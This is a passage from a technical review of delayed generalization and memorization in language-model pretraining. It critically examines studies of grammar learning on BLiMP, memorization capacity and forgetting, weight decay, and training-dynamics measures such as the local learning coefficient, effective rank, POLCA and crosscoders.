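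To rule out chance, they divided the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and measured the delay each time. If $c$ of the random splits have a delay at least as long as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{1001}.$$

The real delay was significant at the 5% level in 13 of the 17 testable runs, which covered six types of grammar. Chance alone would produce about one. All 13 came from the five types in the table.

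The sixth type, a second version of determiner and noun agreement, showed no delay in any run, so Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Their statement that delays occur across five types of grammar therefore partly reflects selection, and it would be fairer to say that delays occurred in five of the six types.

Those six came from the 67 types in BLiMP. Models learned 19 of the 67 too early and did not reach 80% accuracy on another 27. Another six were excluded because no short phrase captures the contrast. The rest either had too few exposed pairs or had unexposed pairs on which accuracy never reached 80%. These exclusions make sense for measuring a delay, but they remove the most extreme cases. In one type with irregular nouns, accuracy on the unexposed pairs peaked at 54%, barely better than guessing. A longer run could have shown whether the model eventually generalized.

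### Whether exposure causes the delay

The random splits rule out group size and luck as explanations for the delay, but they don't establish that seeing the phrases explains it, because exposed phrases differ from unexposed ones in other ways. For example, a phrase that occurs in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words. A random split spreads common and rare words evenly over both groups, so it would remove the delay even if word frequency were the whole explanation.

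Noun frequency could easily matter this early in training. To assign "this sketch" a higher probability than "this sketches", a model has to have learned that "sketch" is singular, which takes a number of examples of the noun. It could apply one general rule from the start and extend it to more nouns as it learns them. Unexposed pairs would then lag behind even if the model never memorized a phrase.

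Muckatira and colleagues cite a study of fully trained models in which word frequency had only a small effect on performance on grammatical tasks. This result is compatible with either explanation, because both predict that the gap closes once the model knows most of the words.

The timing of exposure offers a way to test whether reading a phrase helps or the exposed phrases are merely easier. A phrase counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if it first occurs at step 1,900. If reading the phrase helps, pairs whose phrases first occur late should behave like unexposed pairs until then. If the phrases are merely easier, these pairs should do well from early on. Matching the groups for the frequency of their individual words would also help. The clearest experiment would remove some of the phrases from one model's training text but not another's, then compare the two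 models on the same pairs.

### How large the gap is

The delay also seems to reflect a small difference in performance. On the sentences with "there", accuracy on the unexposed pairs in one run took 600 steps to rise from 70% to 80%. At that rate, a delay of 400 to 500 steps corresponds to a difference of seven or eight percentage points. The gap in modular addition was far wider.

The models were also still fitting their training text, with loss falling from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking but acknowledge that it lacks the long gap between fitting the training data and generalizing seen in the original experiments. If exposure is the cause, the result is delayed generalization in the broad sense.

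They also checked a continuous score, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. For determiners and nouns, this score was −2.34 at step 200, when the model preferred the wrong sentence in 83% of pairs. It reached 0.23 at step 500 and 3.12 at step 2,000. The improvement in grammar is therefore not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. But they give this score for each type of grammar as a whole, so it is unclear whether the delay between the groups would look the same.

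The 35- and 130-million-parameter models also generally did better on exposed pairs than on unexposed ones. On most types, the smaller model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs earlier than the larger one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to find general patterns sooner. But the larger model also trained with half the learning rate, which alone could explain the difference.

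### What changed inside the grammar models

The study followed four internal quantities, none of which required a known circuit. The simplest is code length, the number of bits needed to encode the critical phrase of a grammatical sentence using the model's own probabilities:

$$-\sum_{i} \log_2 p(x_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Most of the reduction in code length for the unexposed phrases came during the delay, with little afterwards. Muckatira and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern. But code length is just the loss on a short phrase, and the loss on all text was falling fastest in the same period. Three quarters of the drop in overall loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had occurred by step 600. Comparing the unexposed phrases with phrases unrelated to the grammar would show whether the unexposed ones improved more.

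The next measure uses the difference between the model's internal states for the correct and incorrect sentence in each pair. Averaging these differences over the exposed pairs gives a direction that should also separate correct from incorrect sentences in the unexposed pairs. The separation became clearer in three types of grammar. Irregular past forms were separable early, before the model reached 80% accuracy on them. When the noun in a subject and verb pair changed, the separation stayed close to chance even though accuracy passed 80% in two of the three runs. Missing an ability the model has would make the measure unreliable as a warning.

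Effective rank estimates how many independent directions these differences cover, much like Xu's participation ratio. For all five types, it rose early, fluctuated during the delay and ended higher than it began. This rise is unexpected given the work on modular addition, where the weights concentrated on a few frequencies as the network generalized. The two quantities describe different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that generalization always simplifies a model's internals.

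Muckatira and colleagues also measured how strongly the word that changes attends to the word that determines its form. Between step 100 and the point at which the unexposed pairs reached 80%, the largest increases occurred in only a few of the model's 64 heads. For determiners and nouns, one head's attention rose by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That head may not have learned anything about grammar. In "this sketch", the determining word comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would show the same increase. Such heads form early in training for other reasons, including their role in induction. The same head also had the largest increase for two other types of phrase in which the determining word is adjacent, such as "Paula references" and "the mushroom went". Testing sentences with an adjective in between, such as "this old sketch", would distinguish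 the two possibilities, and removing the head would show whether the model relies on it for grammar.

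## Whether memorized content is removed during pretraining

A model can learn to handle new examples and still keep the answers it memorized for old ones. A network trained on modular addition began to answer new sums correctly only during the phase called cleanup, as the memorized answers faded. Researchers have studied cleanup in language models less than the other two phases.

### What would count as cleanup

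A language model goes through cleanup only if its memorized content declines while the general mechanism stays in place. The decline must also improve performance on unseen text by removing interference from memorized answers, and it must be driven by weight decay or some other regularization.

Language models also lose memorized text through ordinary forgetting. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current batch, and some of these adjustments damage what the model stored from earlier batches. A model that forgets a passage predicts it less well. After cleanup, by contrast, a network still gets its training examples right, because the general circuit now produces the answers.

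Text that follows no rule can't go through cleanup, because a model can only keep it or get worse at predicting it. A test therefore needs examples that share a rule, such as solved exercises that many websites copy. Researchers could take a checkpoint that has memorized these exercises, continue training in several ways, and compare the familiar exercises with new ones:

| | Cleanup | Forgetting |
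|---|---|---|
| Familiar exercises | Stay right | Get worse |
| New exercises of the same kind | Improve | Need not change |
| Memory loss without any new data | Continues | Slows or stops |
| Memory loss without weight decay | Slows or stops | Continues |

The third row follows from modular addition, where cleanup happened without any new data.

### How much a model can store

A correct prediction may come from memory or from general knowledge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a second model, the reference, which stands for what anyone could predict from general knowledge. They count only the bits by which the trained model beats the reference:

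$$\text{memorized bits} = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability each model gives to passage $x$. If the reference gives a passage a probability of $2^{-200}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-150}$, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If both give it $2^{-150}$, the passage was merely predictable, and the trained model has memorized zero bits.

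Ideally, the reference model would contain no information about the particular training set, but Morris and colleagues use one trained on a larger body of text that includes the same passages. The count leaves out anything that this model has also memorized, so the estimates for real text may be too low.

To measure capacity, they trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. As they added sequences, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing the weights at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The same approach gave the much lower capacity that Song and Ye used in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, so the figure is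 not universal.

OLMo-7B, an open language model, is a good example because its exact size and training length are public. The parameter and token counts below come from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). For the information in a token, the table uses the validation loss of 2.61 that *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports for a related 1-billion-parameter model.

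| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.89 billion |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 24.8 billion bits (3.1 gigabytes) |
| Training tokens | 2.46 trillion |
| Capacity per training token | 0.01 bits |
| Information per token, beyond what a good model predicts | About 3.8 bits |

The training text therefore holds roughly 370 times as much information as the model could store. A model that used all its capacity to memorize text would be full after about 6.6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training. The calculation extrapolates from far smaller models, but most of the text would not fit even if the capacity were ten times larger. The model could still memorize passages that appear many times.

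Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text, using training sets of different sizes. Test loss rose as the training set approached a model's capacity. Once the set exceeded that capacity, test loss fell and the model memorized less of each passage. They suggest that a model at capacity has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns, and say that "grokking" begins at this point.

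This is a different use of the word, because each point on their curves is a separate model trained on a fixed-size dataset. The curves show that models trained on more text rely less on memory. They don't show that any one model memorized passages and later discarded them. The result is closer to the critical dataset size in modular addition than to cleanup.

### Which passages a model can recite

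Following individual passages through training is more direct. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan et al., 2022) counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it above all others. This measures accuracy on the training text, so it includes words the model could predict without memorizing them. Larger models memorized faster and forgot less. As models forgot, the share of tokens still memorized levelled off at a "forgetting baseline", which was higher for larger models.

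Biderman and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to Pythia, in which the model is given the first 32 tokens of a passage and has to produce the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found memorization grows with model size and is predictable during pretraining. When Eichin and colleagues tried to reproduce passages from the study's public list of memorized passages, 10 to 20% failed, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed at least one of the 32 tokens.

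The stricter test can still count general knowledge as memory. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that took 1,000 passages an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint could recite, removed every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model. The retrained model could still recite more than 60% of them. Many of the memorized documents were licenses, which often exist in several similar versions, so the retrained model may have learned the wording from near-copies. A change in the number of passages a model can recite is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model that never saw them.

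Eichin and colleagues followed 64 memorized passages of mostly natural English through each model's checkpoints, together with 64 comparison passages that the finished model couldn't recite. Half of the memorized passages occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest five times or fewer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the frequent passages diverged from the loss on the comparison passages after 256 steps, and the loss on the rare ones did so after 1,000. By step 10,000, the model ranked the right token first for over 80% of the memorized text. Its score on the grammar test BLiMP had levelled off by about the same point.

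Memorization and basic grammar therefore developed together, with no long period of memorizing first. The loss on the memorized passages stayed stable afterwards, but Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model could recite. Their sample leaves out anything the model had memorized and then lost, so the stable loss is not evidence against cleanup. To detect cleanup, researchers would have to pick passages that the model could recite at an early checkpoint and measure the loss on them at later checkpoints.

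### How inserted questions fade

Bordt and colleagues avoided this problem by adding benchmark questions to the training data themselves. They then compared the model's results on those questions with its results on similar questions it had never seen. Taking the difference removes general ability from the measurement. They also filtered out near-duplicates so that the model could not learn the answer to one question from another.

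In one run, a 124-million-parameter model was trained on some questions 144 times over a stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. After 12.5 billion tokens of other text, it did no better on these questions than on unseen ones. In a second experiment, each question from four benchmarks was inserted four times into the training data of OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps of training on ordinary text.

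Performance on the familiar questions got worse, as in ordinary forgetting. Bordt and colleagues also ran versions of the two tests in the last rows of the first table. When they continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the model's advantage on familiar questions levelled off above zero, so complete forgetting depended on new text. This probably explains the baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found, since most of their experiments trained models repeatedly on a small collection of text. The model still forgot when Bordt and colleagues switched off weight decay.

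Both results suggest overwriting, but neither rules out a slower cleanup. Weight decay was so weak in the small model that its random starting weights still contributed a little at the end of a normal run. The questions were also absent from the later training data, whereas the modular addition network kept training on the sums whose memorized answers it discarded.

### What weight decay contributes

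Weight decay speeds up forgetting. Bordt and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint with four strengths of weight decay, keeping everything else equal. To show the forgetting, they plotted 120 training steps for the strongest setting and 62,500 for the usual setting of 0.1.

They compared the speed of forgetting with how fast weight decay shrinks the direct contribution of an old training step. After steps 1 to $T$, the share that remains is

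$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (1-\gamma_i\lambda),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Forgetting was faster than this at all four strengths. The formula needs only the training settings, so they could apply it to models too expensive to retrain. In OLMo-7B, the contributions from the first 40% of training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

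Bordt and colleagues conclude that these models have probably forgotten their earliest data. But the formula applies equally to what the models learned about grammar in those early steps, and they still know grammar. General abilities can survive because later text keeps reinforcing them, while a passage that appeared only once is not reinforced. Weight decay and new text together could therefore remove isolated memories and leave general mechanisms intact. This would meet part of the definition of cleanup, but it could happen even if the memories were harmless.

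Eichin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of weight decay and other text on passages in Pythia. Any part of a training step changes the loss on a passage by

$$-\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert \cos(g,u),$$

where $u$ is what that part subtracts from the weights and $g$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. If the cosine is positive, that part of the step makes the passage easier to predict. If it is negative, the step damages the memory of the passage.

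For the frequent passages in the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine was negative for both other training text and weight decay, mostly in the lowest layers. For the rare passages, it was close to zero over much of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs repeated exposure to the frequent passages because training keeps damaging its memory of them, while it stores the rare ones where other updates barely affect them. The model could still reproduce the frequent passages at the end, which suggests that repetition repaired the damage about as fast as it occurred.

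The damage was smaller in larger models. In the largest ones, weight decay slightly helped memorization on average, the opposite of what cleanup requires. This evidence is indirect because Eichin and colleagues simulated one training step per checkpoint and left out the optimizer's momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier ones. A cosine also gives only the direction of an effect, so we can't tell from it whether weight decay or other text did more damage.

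### Whether less memorization helps on new text

Cleanup also requires that losing memorized content makes a model better at predicting new text. Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they subtracted the finished model's loss on its training text from its loss on held-out text. This gap, a rough measure of memorization, shrank with every increase in weight decay.

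At 20 training tokens per parameter, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.6 reduced both the gap and the validation loss. At 1.0, the gap was smaller still, but the validation loss was higher than at 0.6. With seven times as much training text, the usual setting was the best of the three they tried:

| Weight decay | Validation loss at 140 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 |
| 0.3 | 2.621 |
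| 1.0 | 2.706 |

A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of new text. Even where the gap and the validation loss fell together, removing memorized content may not be the reason, because weight decay also affects training stability and the effective step size. The experiment also compares only finished models, so it doesn't show whether any of them memorized text and then lost it.

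The models with more weight decay did better after fine-tuning, including the long-trained ones whose validation loss was worse. Han and colleagues suggest that a model that overfits less to the pretraining text can learn new things more easily. If so, the benefit of losing memorized content might appear in later training rather than in the pretraining loss, but they did not separate this from the other effects of weight decay.

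They also cite a study in which stronger weight decay improved the loss of models trained for several passes over their data. Repeating data makes pretraining more like the grokking experiments, so multi-pass training would be a sensible place to look for cleanup.

### Why excluded loss is hard to compute

The clearest sign that a network trained on modular addition was losing its memorized answers came from excluded loss, the training loss computed after removing the general solution from the output. None of these memorization studies computes an equivalent for a language model. To do so, researchers would have to know which components implement the general solution, and for most abilities they don't.

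Memorization might depend on the same components as ordinary language processing. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by freezing parts of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and training the rest on repeated passages. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention heads still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model trained with no weights frozen. It could largely reuse the attention heads it had developed for ordinary language. When the passage appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen heads couldn't memorize it.

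Removing such heads would raise the loss on a memorized passage even if the model had been producing it from memory. Excluded loss worked in modular addition because removing five frequencies left the memorized answers intact.

Removing the memorized part and keeping the rest is easier, and it is closer to restricted loss. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of finished Pythia models by how much they had helped the model learn the memorized passages, then set the top ones to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 stopped it from reciting any of the passages and changed the loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) similarly prunes attention heads in finished Pythia and GPT-2-XL models and measures the number of memorized passages and the quality of ordinary predictions.

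If memorized content were interfering with general predictions, removing it should improve them, as it did in modular addition. Eichin and colleagues report no such improvement. Removing the attention head with the largest effect on memorization raised the loss on the comparison passages by about 0.25. But they tested only finished models, so any interference could have ended earlier in training. Repeating the removal at each checkpoint would show whether it ever improves the loss on new text.

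Researchers may be able to measure a true excluded loss for abilities whose circuits they already understand. For example, they could remove the induction heads at every checkpoint and measure the loss on repeated names, both in passages that appear many times in the training data and in new ones. If the loss on the familiar passages rose over training, the model would be relying less on memory and more on copying from the context. Researchers would also have to remove unrelated heads for comparison, because reciting a passage from memory may itself depend on attention.

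## Measures that need no known circuit

Nanda and colleagues suggested task-independent measures for abilities whose circuits are unknown. Such a measure could in principle reveal an unexpected ability, whereas a prefix-matching score finds only induction heads.

But the overall loss needs no circuit either, so a useful warning would have to come before the ability, indicate which ability is coming, and do both better than the loss curve. The studies below applied their measures to very different models:

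| Measure | Applied to |
|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | A language model with 3 million parameters and a smaller regression model |
| Effective rank and spectral decay | Pythia and OLMo-2 models with up to 12 billion parameters |
| Loss decomposition | Three-digit addition and a 40-million-parameter model of Wikipedia |
| Sparse features shared between checkpoints | Pythia |
| Weight norm, attention sparsity and tree-structuredness | Small transformers with delayed generalization on artificial language tasks |

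### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a model's current solution is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, whose best value is 0, and the loss rises as $w^2$ on either side. If we allow an extra loss of $\varepsilon$, the weight can lie anywhere between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the loss rises as $w^4$ instead, it is flatter near 0 and the range is wider. The table gives the width of the range.

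| Extra loss allowed | Loss $= w^2$ | Loss $= 100w^2$ | Loss $= w^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The LLC, $\lambda$, describes how fast this range shrinks as the allowance shrinks. With many weights, the range becomes a volume $V$, and for small $\varepsilon$ (leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears)

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

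The LLC is 1/2 for both quadratic valleys, because each range shrinks tenfold when the allowance shrinks a hundredfold. It is 1/4 for the quartic valley. The LLC therefore depends on the power with which the loss rises, not on how steep the valley is. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes zero, so the LLC works roughly like half the number of weights in use.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by repeatedly nudging a checkpoint's weights at random, while pulling them toward low loss and back toward their starting values $w^*$. They then compute

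$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the nudged models} - \text{loss at } w^*\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Without the pull toward $w^*$, the average rise in loss would be $1/(2n\beta)$ in a quadratic valley and $1/(4n\beta)$ in a quartic one, so the formula gives the right answers of 1/2 and 1/4.

The theory behind the local learning coefficient applies at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) can't guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they expect the order of the values to be right. The estimates also take a lot of computing power, about 200 hours on a data-centre GPU for a single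 training run of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained that two-layer model, which had attention heads but no MLP layers, on a public text collection. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then tested what the model had learned in each.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
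| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows another |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed, and the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

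Runs from other seeds divided into similar stages. The boundaries matched independently measured changes, which is good evidence that the LLC detects real developments. The fifth stage could be a false alarm or a change that nobody has identified. The follow-up *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in that stage as undetermined.

The LLC did not predict the changes in behaviour, though. The stages coincided with them, and a plateau is recognizable only after the curve has started to move again. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat.

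The earliest sign of the induction circuit came from a measure designed for circuits. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the model's internal states, before their attention patterns or the model's output had measurably changed. This measure is a better candidate for a progress measure of induction than the LLC, but Hoogland and colleagues applied it to heads whose later roles they already knew.

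### Whether a falling LLC means generalization

A fall in the LLC during training resembles the cleanup phase of grokking, in which a simpler solution replaces memorized answers. Singular learning theory gives some reason to expect such a change. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the data, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

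$$n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its loss on $n$ examples. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. The simpler one wins until there are about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one wins after that. If two solutions have equal loss, as the memorized and general solutions to modular addition nearly do on the training set, the one with the lower LLC always wins.

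Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection between the two as an analogy. They don't know why the LLC fell in the third stage, and they consider such stages an open problem for theories of how networks develop.

Their second experiment shows that a fall in the LLC isn't always progress. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear function from examples in its input. Late in training, the LLC fell markedly. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. It had become simpler by specializing in its training distribution, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in grokking.

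### The complexity of individual heads

A single LLC for the entire model does not show where a change happened, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated it for one attention head at a time in the same two-layer architecture, holding all other weights fixed.

The heads' curves started similar and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified separately, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. In the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high values had memorized many common token sequences.

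They also changed the text used for the estimate. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. An ablation supported this hypothesis, since removing the head did the most harm on passages with punctuation and special characters.

In another test, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues replaced the text with the output of a one-layer model, which can predict only simple sequences. From about the third stage, the values on this artificial text fell relative to those on ordinary text. The fall was largest in a group that included first-layer heads for common sequences. They interpret this as the heads losing information about simple patterns as they start to work together on more complex ones. This reorganization is different from cleanup in modular addition, because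 simple patterns also hold in text the model has never seen.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated the version of the LLC for individual components only on toy models. They describe the evidence for the LLC in general as largely retrospective and say nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition in advance.

### The shape of internal representations

Measures of representation geometry take less computing power, and researchers have already applied them to much larger models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran each checkpoint on a set of web texts and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each text. They measured how evenly these states spread across the directions of the representation space.

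The first measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the states make substantial use of:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$. Four directions with equal shares give a rank of 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the rank is about 2.6. The second measure, spectral decay, is the exponent $\alpha$ in

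$$\text{variation along direction } i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

with the directions ordered from largest to smallest. At $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth as much variation as the first, and at $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2, the loss fell almost steadily while the geometry of the hidden states went through three phases. The states first collapsed onto a few directions, then expanded as their effective rank grew two- to threefold, and later contracted again. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call these phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking.

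They compared the phases with a measure they call distributional memorization, which is the rank correlation between the language model's probabilities and those of a simple counting model on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. To predict a token, the counting model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and looks up what followed it. In Pythia, the correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time of the peak, and most of the improvement came during the contraction.

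### Why these phases are not the phases of grokking

Li, Agrawal and colleagues write that TriviaQA accuracy "groks" and suggest that the contraction may help explain grokking. The resemblance to grokking is weaker than this suggests. In nearly 89% of cases, the counting model relied on five tokens or fewer, so agreement with it mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases, which also help to predict new text. The study didn't compare questions whose answers the language model had and hadn't seen, so it didn't measure a gap between training and test performance.

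Their explanation of the contraction also fits modular addition poorly. Their simplified linear model went through all three phases only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, the contraction disappeared. The modular addition network met neither condition, since its 113 answers were about equally common and its internal states had 128 dimensions. If the linear model is a good guide, the contraction in language models and the concentration on a few frequencies in modular addition have different causes.

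The phases also don't show which abilities will improve, only that some might when the effective rank starts to fall. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the contraction, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 seems to have gone through both phases again later in training.

An ablation makes the link between contraction and ability harder to interpret. Contraction concentrates variation in the largest directions, but removing the ten largest from the finished 1-billion-parameter Pythia changed its SciQ accuracy only from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%. Li, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the model needs the whole range of directions, and they call their findings primarily correlational. These results also mean that the directions that dominate the measure aren't necessarily the ones that matter for the test.

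Internal measurements may not be needed to find phases like these. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds phases from model outputs alone. Models first match the overall frequency of individual words, then rely less on it and more on five-word sequences. After the earliest training steps, simple statistics like these explained at least half of the variation in the models' predictions. An internal measure would have to improve on these output statistics as well as on the loss.

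### Taking the loss apart

The loss curve may look smooth only because it averages many sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate these changes by example and by direction of movement in the weights. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss on an example $x$ between two checkpoints into parts:

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \big(\text{slope of } L(x) \text{ along } b\big) \times \big(\text{movement of the weights along } b\big)$$

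Each $b$ is a direction in which the overall loss curved especially strongly at some point in training. If the weights move by 0.1 along a direction in which an example's loss has a slope of −3, POLCA credits that direction with lowering the example's loss by 0.3. The full method also corrects for the curvature of the overall loss. POLCA keeps a running total of these credits over training and groups examples whose totals follow similar curves.

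The method was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill to look for was already known: carrying a 1 into the next digit.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after the loss had flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss credited to individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

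Carries occur in roughly half of random sums at each position where they are possible, so grouping by ordinary loss didn't isolate the skill at all. POLCA had an advantage in the middle column because it forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure group. But one of the two most important directions already produced a group with 90% carries, which would be hard to explain by luck.

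The last column is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough using the formula that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT, which picks the sharpest bend in a curve. Even a curve that changes gradually has a sharpest bend. As printed, the formula also marks the end of a drop in loss instead of its start.

In the Wikipedia model, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group that could be described with no more than two parts of speech. One such group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Moving the weights along another direction made one kind of noun phrase easier to predict and another kind harder, so an average over both would hide much of the change.

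POLCA comes closer than the LLC or effective rank to identifying an ability, because a researcher can read the examples it groups together. It also detects changes that aren't visible in the ordinary loss. But researchers can't use it in its present form to predict a change, because it needs the whole training run to choose which directions to keep. It also requires many closely spaced checkpoints and a compute-intensive calculation of curvature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models.

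For large models, tracking the loss on individual tokens may be more practical. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for a million held-out tokens in five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens suddenly rose or fell at similar points in every run. This method shows when particular predictions changed, but it can't separate the effects of several skills on the same token.

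### Following features across checkpoints

A more descriptive approach translates a model's internal states into features, patterns that often have a recognizable meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each internal state from a few of them. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they can't easily match the features in one dictionary to those in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that even a different random seed produces a partly different dictionary.

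A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary across several checkpoints. Each feature has a single activation shared by all the checkpoints and a separate direction at each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out*, which credits the approach to Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and Ge and colleagues (2026), applies it to the weights that turn internal states into token scores. The length of a feature's direction at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature affects those scores at that point in training.

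*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints and measures each feature's importance by its effect on the output. The table shows how the effects of three features divide among Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
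| "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |

The first two features lost importance over training, while the third almost vanished and then returned. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have revealed that temporary drop. The study also reports that detectors of particular tokens developed into more abstract features, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off. A model's internal features can therefore reorganize after accuracy improves as well as before.

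Features are easier to name than an effective rank, but a shared dictionary makes their early history harder to interpret. The crosscoder computes a feature's activation from all the checkpoints together, so later checkpoints can help determine whether the feature is active on a given input. If a feature appears at an early checkpoint, that doesn't prove the early model could already detect the pattern by itself. Researchers would need to build the dictionary from early checkpoints alone before using it to forecast a later ability.

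### A comparison on delayed generalization

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested several internal measures more directly, on models that generalized late. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, they trained transformers on artificial tasks that two different rules could solve. One task was to turn statements into questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that has barked can swim", and only the second produces a proper question.

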